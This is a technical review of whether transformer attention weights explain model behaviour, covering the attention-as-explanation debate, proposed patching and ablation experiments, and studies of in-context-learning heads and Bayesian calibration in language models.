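Researchers argued about what attention weights explain before anyone used them to study in-context learning. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, then use one attention layer to weigh the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

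Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of each word's importance, and whether changing the weights changes the model's output. Neither held consistently. For one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

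Their results also suggest a cause. A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector, so weight on "was" can bring in information about "waste". When they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on movie reviews. The same problem could affect the coordinate-copying model. By layer 8, each coordinate token has had seven layers to collect information from earlier tokens, so weight on a token needn't mean that the head copies that token's own entry.

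In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them, and had searched for new weights separately for each text. Such a search doesn't show that any trained network would produce those weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. (The alternative weights for the input with surviving entries 1, 1 and −1 are open to the same objection, since they were chosen for that input alone.)

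Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On movie reviews, one such network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. So very different weights can come from a properly trained model, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. But the imitator's weights were less informative. A simple model that processed each word separately scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The imitator's weights also did worse on two of the other three datasets, and equally well on the third.

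They also retrained the models with the attention weights frozen at uniform values. For sorting news articles by topic, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention weights can't explain much about a model that hardly needs them, so this is a sensible first check for any claim about attention. On the coordinate-copying task, a model with uniform weights in its last layer might still succeed by filtering the entries in earlier layers. That would show that the task doesn't require the even split.

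### Solving a bracket language with almost any attention pattern

The recurrent networks in this dispute had a single attention layer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, raised a similar problem for transformers, using strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". To predict the type of a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The obvious solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that did so.

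Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't show the expected pattern. Models with different random starting weights had very different attention maps. Across 40 starting points, the average squared difference between two maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for maps generated at random.

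The models can do this because a matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next. If the two brackets in a pair contribute opposite vectors, they cancel out in the head's output, leaving only the unmatched brackets' contributions. A feed-forward network can then identify the most recent unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that this is possible even if the head attends equally to every token, and the models they trained with uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

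How much the attention pattern can vary depends on the rest of the model. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference between attention maps fell from more than 2 to 0.24. The coordinate-copying models had eight layers, twice as many as the construction needs, so different training runs could plausibly produce different patterns. Abernethy and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we don't know how often the even split appears.

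Wen and colleagues show that good predictions don't imply a particular attention pattern, though they acknowledge that interpretable patterns can still emerge. An observed pattern therefore needs testing, but their result is no reason to dismiss it.

### What recent work adds

Recent papers have emphasized intervention more. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to a human expert, from faithful ones, which correctly identify what the model uses. An explanation based on an even split of attention over the surviving hypotheses is highly plausible but may not be faithful. The review also cites a finding that heads with high attention weights on adjacent tokens were among the least important when researchers removed them. If the even split in the published prompt came from a preference for recent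 tokens, the head could be just as unimportant.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of four language models. This raised the average attention to these tokens by 16–24%, but it had no effect on the predictions of two models, seemed to harm a third and had mixed effects on the fourth. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without causing it.

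This is weak evidence about a specific head. An intervention on all heads at once can combine helpful and harmful effects, and an average over heads hides the few that matter. Two of the models also had only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention at a distance of five tokens but looked for effects on predictions at distances of 40 to 90.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 shows that more precise tests are possible in small models. Mohammadpour and Franke, and Todd and colleagues in their patching experiments, each changed a representation inside the model and compared the new prediction with a specific expected value.

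### The case for reading attention maps

The best defense of attention maps is that the weights, unlike an explanation a researcher constructs after the fact, are part of the computation. If a head gives a token zero weight, that token contributes nothing through that head. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, dispute the formal arguments against attention as explanation. They propose separating out the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, and report that this part has a causal role in predictions on language tasks that require context. In the example with surviving entries 1, 1 and −1, the part that affects the output is the division of weight between the 1s and the −1.

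The even split also has an advantage over the word weights in a movie review, because Bayes' rule gives the exact weights for every prompt in advance, and almost any other pattern would conflict with them. If a head matched these values over thousands of prompts with different version spaces, and the weights didn't change with the current entries, coincidence would be a poor explanation, and some part of the model would have to be tracking the version space. The published evidence is far from this standard, but the measurements are easy to make.

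Even with perfect agreement, we would still need to find out whether the prediction depends on the weights and where the model eliminates hypotheses. Three experiments on the coordinate-copying model could answer both questions.

### Replacing a label token

Activation patching can show what a label token contains. The experiment needs two prompts with the same inputs and different labels:

| Prompt | Label of (1, 1, −1, −1, −1) | Label of (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1) | Version space | Best guess for (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1) |
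|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true coordinate 3 | −1 | 1 | {3, 5} | 0 |
| B, true coordinate 1 | 1 | −1 | {1} | −1 |

Run the model on prompt A, but replace the residual stream at the second label token with the one from prompt B. What happens next depends on what that token holds:

| What the second label token holds | Late weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from its own example only | All on coordinate 4 | 1 |
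| The combined result of both examples | All on coordinate 1 | −1 |
| Nothing that later layers still need | Half each on coordinates 3 and 5 | 0 |

Coordinate 4 appears because it is the only one that fits the first label from prompt A and the second label from prompt B. Neither prompt alone would make the model choose it, so this result would be strong evidence that the model combines the two examples.

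Repeating the replacement at every layer would help show where the model combines the examples. Before layer 1, the replacement only changes the label, so any model that tracks the version space should choose coordinate 4. If the choice moves to coordinate 1 at a later layer, the label token has combined the examples by then, as in the construction. If the choice stays at coordinate 4 until the replacement stops having an effect, the model combines the examples somewhere else, probably at the prediction token. A mixture of the two results would suggest that the model combines them in both places.

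### Forcing the late weights

To test whether the prediction depends on the late weights, run prompt A normally up to layer 8, then overwrite the head's weights at the last prediction token. The normal prediction is 0. Two forced patterns are enough to distinguish three accounts:

| Account | All weight on coordinate 1 | All weight on coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The head copies the entries, and the model outputs the result | −1 | 1 |
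| Earlier layers have already removed the ruled-out entries | About 0 | Above 0 |
| The answer reaches the output by another route | 0 | 0 |

A control is to put half the weight on coordinate 2 and half on coordinate 5, which hold 1 and −1. The prediction should stay at 0 if the head copies only the entries. If it changes, the value vectors must contain something else that the model uses.

Forced weights can mislead if they put the model in a state that never occurred in training. In its definition of faithfulness, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training covered. Putting all the weight on coordinate 1 partly meets this condition, because a model that follows the version space puts all its weight there on prompt B. But the rest of the residual stream still comes from prompt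 A, and that combination never occurred in training. Intervening in the last layer limits the problem, because the mismatch can affect few later components.

The reverse experiment tests whether the version space affects the prediction only through these weights. The model runs on prompt B with its late weights forced to those from prompt A, half on coordinate 3 and half on coordinate 5. If there is no other route, the prediction should change from −1 to 0. If it stays close to −1, information about the version space is reaching the output without the late weights.

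### Removing the layer that combines the examples

Abernethy and colleagues expect that layer 6, where the prediction token attends to earlier labels, combines the evidence. An ablation could test this by replacing the output of layer 6's attention head at the prediction token with its average over many prompts. The head would then pass later layers a vector of the usual size that carries no information about the current prompt. The ablation should leave the feed-forward network in place, since that network may do much of the numerical computation.

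In a second version, leave the head in place but force it to attend only to the latest label. For prompt A, the accounts predict:

| Account | Head's output replaced | Head limited to the latest label |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 combines evidence from separate labels | Even over all five coordinates; prediction 0.2 | Even over coordinates 2, 3 and 5; prediction 1/3 |
| The latest label token already holds the combined result, and layer 6 reads it | Even over all five coordinates; prediction 0.2 | Even over coordinates 3 and 5; prediction 0 |
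| The model combines the evidence elsewhere | Even over coordinates 3 and 5; prediction 0 | Even over coordinates 3 and 5; prediction 0 |

After four examples, the average squared error should also differ, at about 0.80 if the model loses all the evidence, 0.61 if it can use only the latest label, and 0.12 if it still combines all the examples.

If neither version has any effect, layer 6 may still be involved, because another layer could carry the same information. Removing either layer's attention to the labels alone would then change nothing, so the researcher would need to remove it in several layers at once.

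## Do large language models show anything similar?

In an ordinary prompt, the candidate rules are not tokens, so no attention head can spread its weight over them. This is the main obstacle to finding the even-split pattern in a large language model. Consider a prompt that labels sentences with the invented words "foo" and "bar":

| | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | The film was wonderful | foo |
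| Example 2 | The soup was awful | bar |
| Example 3 | The pasta was superb | foo |
| Query | The film was dull | ? |

Two simple rules fit the two examples. One labels by sentiment (foo for praise, bar for complaints) and the other by topic (foo for films, bar for food). A model that keeps both rules as candidates must represent them in its residual stream, though the examples its heads attend to may also give indirect evidence of them. For the query, the sentiment rule gives bar and the topic rule gives foo. A head might therefore split its attention equally between the two examples' labels, but a head with no information about either rule could do the same.

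The third example rules out the topic rule. How it affects the answer depends on how the model uses examples:

- If the model eliminates hypotheses, it drops the topic rule and answers bar.
- If it retrieves a known task, it recognizes sentiment classification from its training and also answers bar. It should then struggle with rules that it never met in training.
- If it copies from similar examples, it looks for sentences that resemble the query. The query shares its topic with example 1, its sentiment with example 2 and neither with example 3, so the third example does not break the tie.

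Research on language models has found good evidence of retrieval and copying, but much less of elimination.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

A function vector is a compact summary of a task, such as translating a word, that certain attention heads produce from the examples. If researchers add this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without useful examples, the model often does the task anyway. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

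To score a head for induction, the researchers gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how much of the head's attention went from each repeated token to the token that had followed its first appearance. For the function-vector score, they averaged the head's output over correct prompts for a task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

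Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, the scores were correlated, so removing the best induction heads could also remove function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

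Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. In the Pythia models, some heads started as induction heads and became function-vector heads during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000.

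These results are evidence for retrieval of a known task. The function-vector score uses a head's average output over prompts with ten correct examples. Ten examples usually make the task clear, and averaging removes whatever is specific to one prompt. A head that still represented two possible rules after two examples could also get a high score, but the score would not show that the head had done this.

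### Heads that narrow down the labels

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) instead divides in-context learning into task recognition (working out which labels are possible) and task learning (working out which inputs get which label).

Each label has a direction in the residual stream that raises that label's output score. The output of a task-recognition head has a large component in the space spanned by the prompt's label directions. A task-learning head mainly widens the gap in score between the correct label and the others. Yang and colleagues looked for both types of head in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using seven text-classification datasets and eight examples per prompt.

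In Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open models, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing the task-learning heads made little difference.

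Induction heads were much more similar to task-recognition heads than to task-learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads fell on average at about the top 20% for task recognition, but only the top 50% for task learning. (Yang and colleagues add that Yin and Steinhardt found a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but that paper reports little overlap and only a correlation between the scores.)

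Task-recognition heads eliminate possible outputs rather than rules. In the film example, they would restrict the answer to foo or bar, which leaves the sentiment and topic rules equally plausible. Task-learning heads help choose between the labels, but the scores don't show whether they do this by retrieving a familiar task or by comparing the query with the examples. The scores also come from prompts with all eight examples, so they don't show how the choice changes as examples are added.

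### Heads that copy from similar examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how late heads use the examples. It studies prompts much like the film example in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). The sentences in each prompt differ in one main respect, such as topic, sentiment or language.

In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the label token that follows it. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads at the end of the prompt then attend to the labels whose stored class matches the query's, and copy those labels.

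Gao and Gao tested these steps with activation patching. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the label tokens' value vectors carried the effect on the answer. When they replaced an example's sentence with one from the other class, the keys, which determine where the readers attend, carried the effect. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class had almost no effect. Removing twenty readers in Qwen3-4B cut the odds in favor of the correct label roughly in half, while removing twenty random heads changed almost nothing.

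The readers divide their attention among tokens that are examples of the same rule, so more matching tokens mean more evidence for that rule. This can look like an even split over hypotheses because all the tokens "fit". One reader put a total of 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, so the average share per label fell from 0.030 to 0.021. In the coordinate-copying task, by contrast, the share per surviving hypothesis rises with more examples.

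The readers also have something like a switch from uncertainty to commitment. The same reader put 0.91 of its attention on the first token, an attention sink, when four examples all had different labels, but 0.21 when two labels each appeared twice. However, the switch responds to repeated labels, whether or not the examples have eliminated any rule. Gao and Gao identified the internal signal for a repeated label and added it to prompts where no label repeated. The reader's attention to the first token fell from 0.91 to 0.37, although the prompts contained no new evidence about the rule.

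This makes the model slow to use its evidence. With one example per class, it gave the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% with two and 96% with six. A Bayesian learner that considered only a few simple rules could often do much better from one example per class.

The circuit therefore copies from similar examples, where "similar" means in a class that the model already represents. The model failed on some rules, such as those about the third letter of a word, however many examples the prompt contained. When the researchers wrote the class into the label tokens by hand for these rules, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later steps could use the information once it was there. These experiments don't explain how a model chooses sentiment over topic when both fit the examples equally well, which is where it would have to eliminate a hypothesis.

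Knowledge from training also affects the answer when the labels are meaningful words. Gao and Gao compared prompts that used natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", with prompts that swapped them, to calculate how much of the model's preference followed the examples and how much followed the words' meanings. In log-odds, the examples contributed 2.7–2.9 nats and the meanings 2.2–2.7, so the two nearly cancelled when the labels were swapped. The fact that the two parts add up, as the log prior and log evidence do in Bayes' rule, is not evidence that the model applies the rule, because any two numbers can be split into half their sum and half their difference.

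### Two rules at once

A model that eliminates hypotheses must first represent more than one of them. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) provides the closest evidence of this. It tests four Qwen and Llama models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the examples use an unknown arithmetic operator, so "3 ? 4 = 7" indicates addition, except for one example changed to follow a different operator, such as "3 ? 4 = 12" for multiplication. The other task uses invented words.

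A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 points on the operator task. Accuracy still dropped substantially when the prompt also contained seven correct examples. When the corruption turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B.

Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect each operator in the models' residual stream. With one corrupted example in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct operator and the corrupted one, most clearly in the early and middle layers. They also changed the prompt to ask for the operator itself and applied the model's output step to the residual stream at each layer. Both operators gained substantial probability only in the late layers. In the last layer, the correct operator had a probability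 of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22.

The model seems to consider both operators as hypotheses, but the probabilities it gives them are far from Bayesian. If each example fits only one of the operators, no operator fits them all, so a sensible learner would have to allow for errors. Under the noise rule used earlier for flipped labels, which divides a hypothesis's likelihood by 9 for each mismatch, seven examples against one would favor the majority operator by 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1. Even two against one would give odds of 9 to 1, but the model's odds were less than 2 to 1. The damage also depended on the corrupted example's position in the prompt, although the order of independent examples should make no difference.

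The probes leave some doubt about what the models represent. A probe for multiplication could respond because one example in the prompt multiplies its numbers, even if the model never represents multiplication as a possible rule for the query.

Jiao and colleagues then identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to certain examples and change their output a lot when those examples are corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, lose the most support for the correct operator. Removing five, eight or ten heads from either group often improved accuracy on the operator task with a corrupted example. The best relative gains were:

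| Model | Vulnerability heads removed | Susceptible heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

Removing random heads lowered accuracy by 0.4–4.9%. The paper's headline gain of "over 10%" is therefore the best case, and it depends on how many heads are removed. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing only five vulnerability heads, rather than eight, had no effect on accuracy.

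The study shows that a model can carry information about two rules at once, but not that it eliminates either one. Heads that pass on the content of individual examples and give some positions too much weight would explain most of the results.

### A direction that tracks uncertainty

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for a general signal of uncertainty rather than for particular rules. They took the value vectors at the last token of each prompt, in the model's last layer, and found the direction along which these vectors varied most between prompts. They report that a vector's position along this direction tracks the model's predictive entropy in most of the models they tested, which came from families including Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

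The correlation on ordinary text is modest, ranging in size from 0.14 to 0.59 in the three models with detailed results. The paper also gives conflicting figures for Pythia-410M, where the main direction accounts for 80% of the variation on mixed prompts according to one passage and 12–25% according to another.

In a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues used prompts with up to eight examples, such as "happy is positive", and calculated how uncertain a Bayesian learner would be for each number of examples. In four models, position along the main direction correlated with this uncertainty at about 0.65–0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation was only 0.03.

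Both quantities could simply be changing with the number of examples. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels within each prompt, which they say removes all the evidence, and found that the movement along the direction largely disappeared. But their Bayesian calculation depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change, so the calculated uncertainty should stay the same. The control suggests that the models respond to whether labels match the words' meanings, which the Bayesian calculation ignores.

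The causal evidence comes only from Pythia-410M, and it is mostly negative. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction from the value vectors in five layers at once, the accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction slightly improved it. The correlation between the direction and the model's entropy did fall, from 0.27 to 0.07, but this follows almost automatically from deleting the direction. They conclude that it is a trace of the computation and not the part that performs it. (A passage elsewhere in the paper wrongly states that they made no such interventions.)

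The paper also treats falling attention entropy as a sign that a model is narrowing down hypotheses. From the first layer to the last, attention entropy fell by 82% in Pythia-410M and 86% in Phi-2, but by only 31% in Llama-3.2-1B and 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, a late head that put nearly all its attention on an attention sink would also have very low entropy, without ruling out any hypotheses.

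Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not identify the hypotheses, so the results are compatible with elimination, retrieval or copying.

### Do the predictions look Bayesian?

Dalal and colleagues instead compared the predictions of five commercial models with the exact answer, without examining the models' internals. They used the involution task on which their small transformer had been almost perfect. Each prompt described a function f that maps the integers 0 to 15 to one another without repeats, listed some pairs, such as f(3) = 9, and ended with a question such as "f(9) = ?" The exact answer depends on how likely it is that f swaps numbers in pairs.

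| Model | How the researchers estimated its probabilities | Entropy error (bits) | Error in probability of the involution class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 samples | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Top five probabilities | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Top five probabilities | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 samples | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | Top five probabilities | 1.07 | 0.42 |
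| Small transformer trained on the task | All probabilities | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Dalal and colleagues describe the commercial models as qualitatively Bayesian because their uncertainty fell with more evidence and their implied class probabilities moved in the right direction. GPT-4o's entropy error was about 55 times the small transformer's, which they report as the calibration gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's entropy error was slightly lower, at 50 times the small transformer's, but its class probabilities were nearly useless.

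The gap reflects prior knowledge as well as reasoning ability. The small transformer had learned from training that half of the functions were involutions, but the commercial models were not told this in their prompts. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would look badly calibrated if it started with a probability of 1% for involutions instead of 50%. After two new pairs and one successful swap, it would give the involution class a probability of 0.15, while the benchmark value is 0.95.

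Estimating probabilities from 20 samples adds another error. After two new pairs, the exact entropy for the first swap question is about 2.5 bits. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 20 answers, their estimated entropy would average only about 2.0 bits. Sampling alone would therefore produce an error of about half a bit here, almost as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5's average error. For the OpenAI models, the researchers had only the five highest probabilities and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outputs. They acknowledge these problems and say the gap shows a direction, not an exact size.

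The five models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Because the test covers only predictions, it can't show whether a model eliminated hypotheses or copied from a similar pair. For example, GPT-4o gave the correct answer a probability of 98.7% when the evidence for an involution was strong, but a head that copies from an earlier pair, like the one Dalal and colleagues proposed for their small transformer, could produce the same result.

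Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. With that prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 6–9% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing one of 16 numbers. GPT-4o had reached 21% when it answered directly. GPT-4o's written reasoning correctly stated that outputs cannot repeat, but it missed the swaps that the model's direct predictions had reflected. Dalal and colleagues used only one prompt template for this comparison, so a different wording might have given different results.
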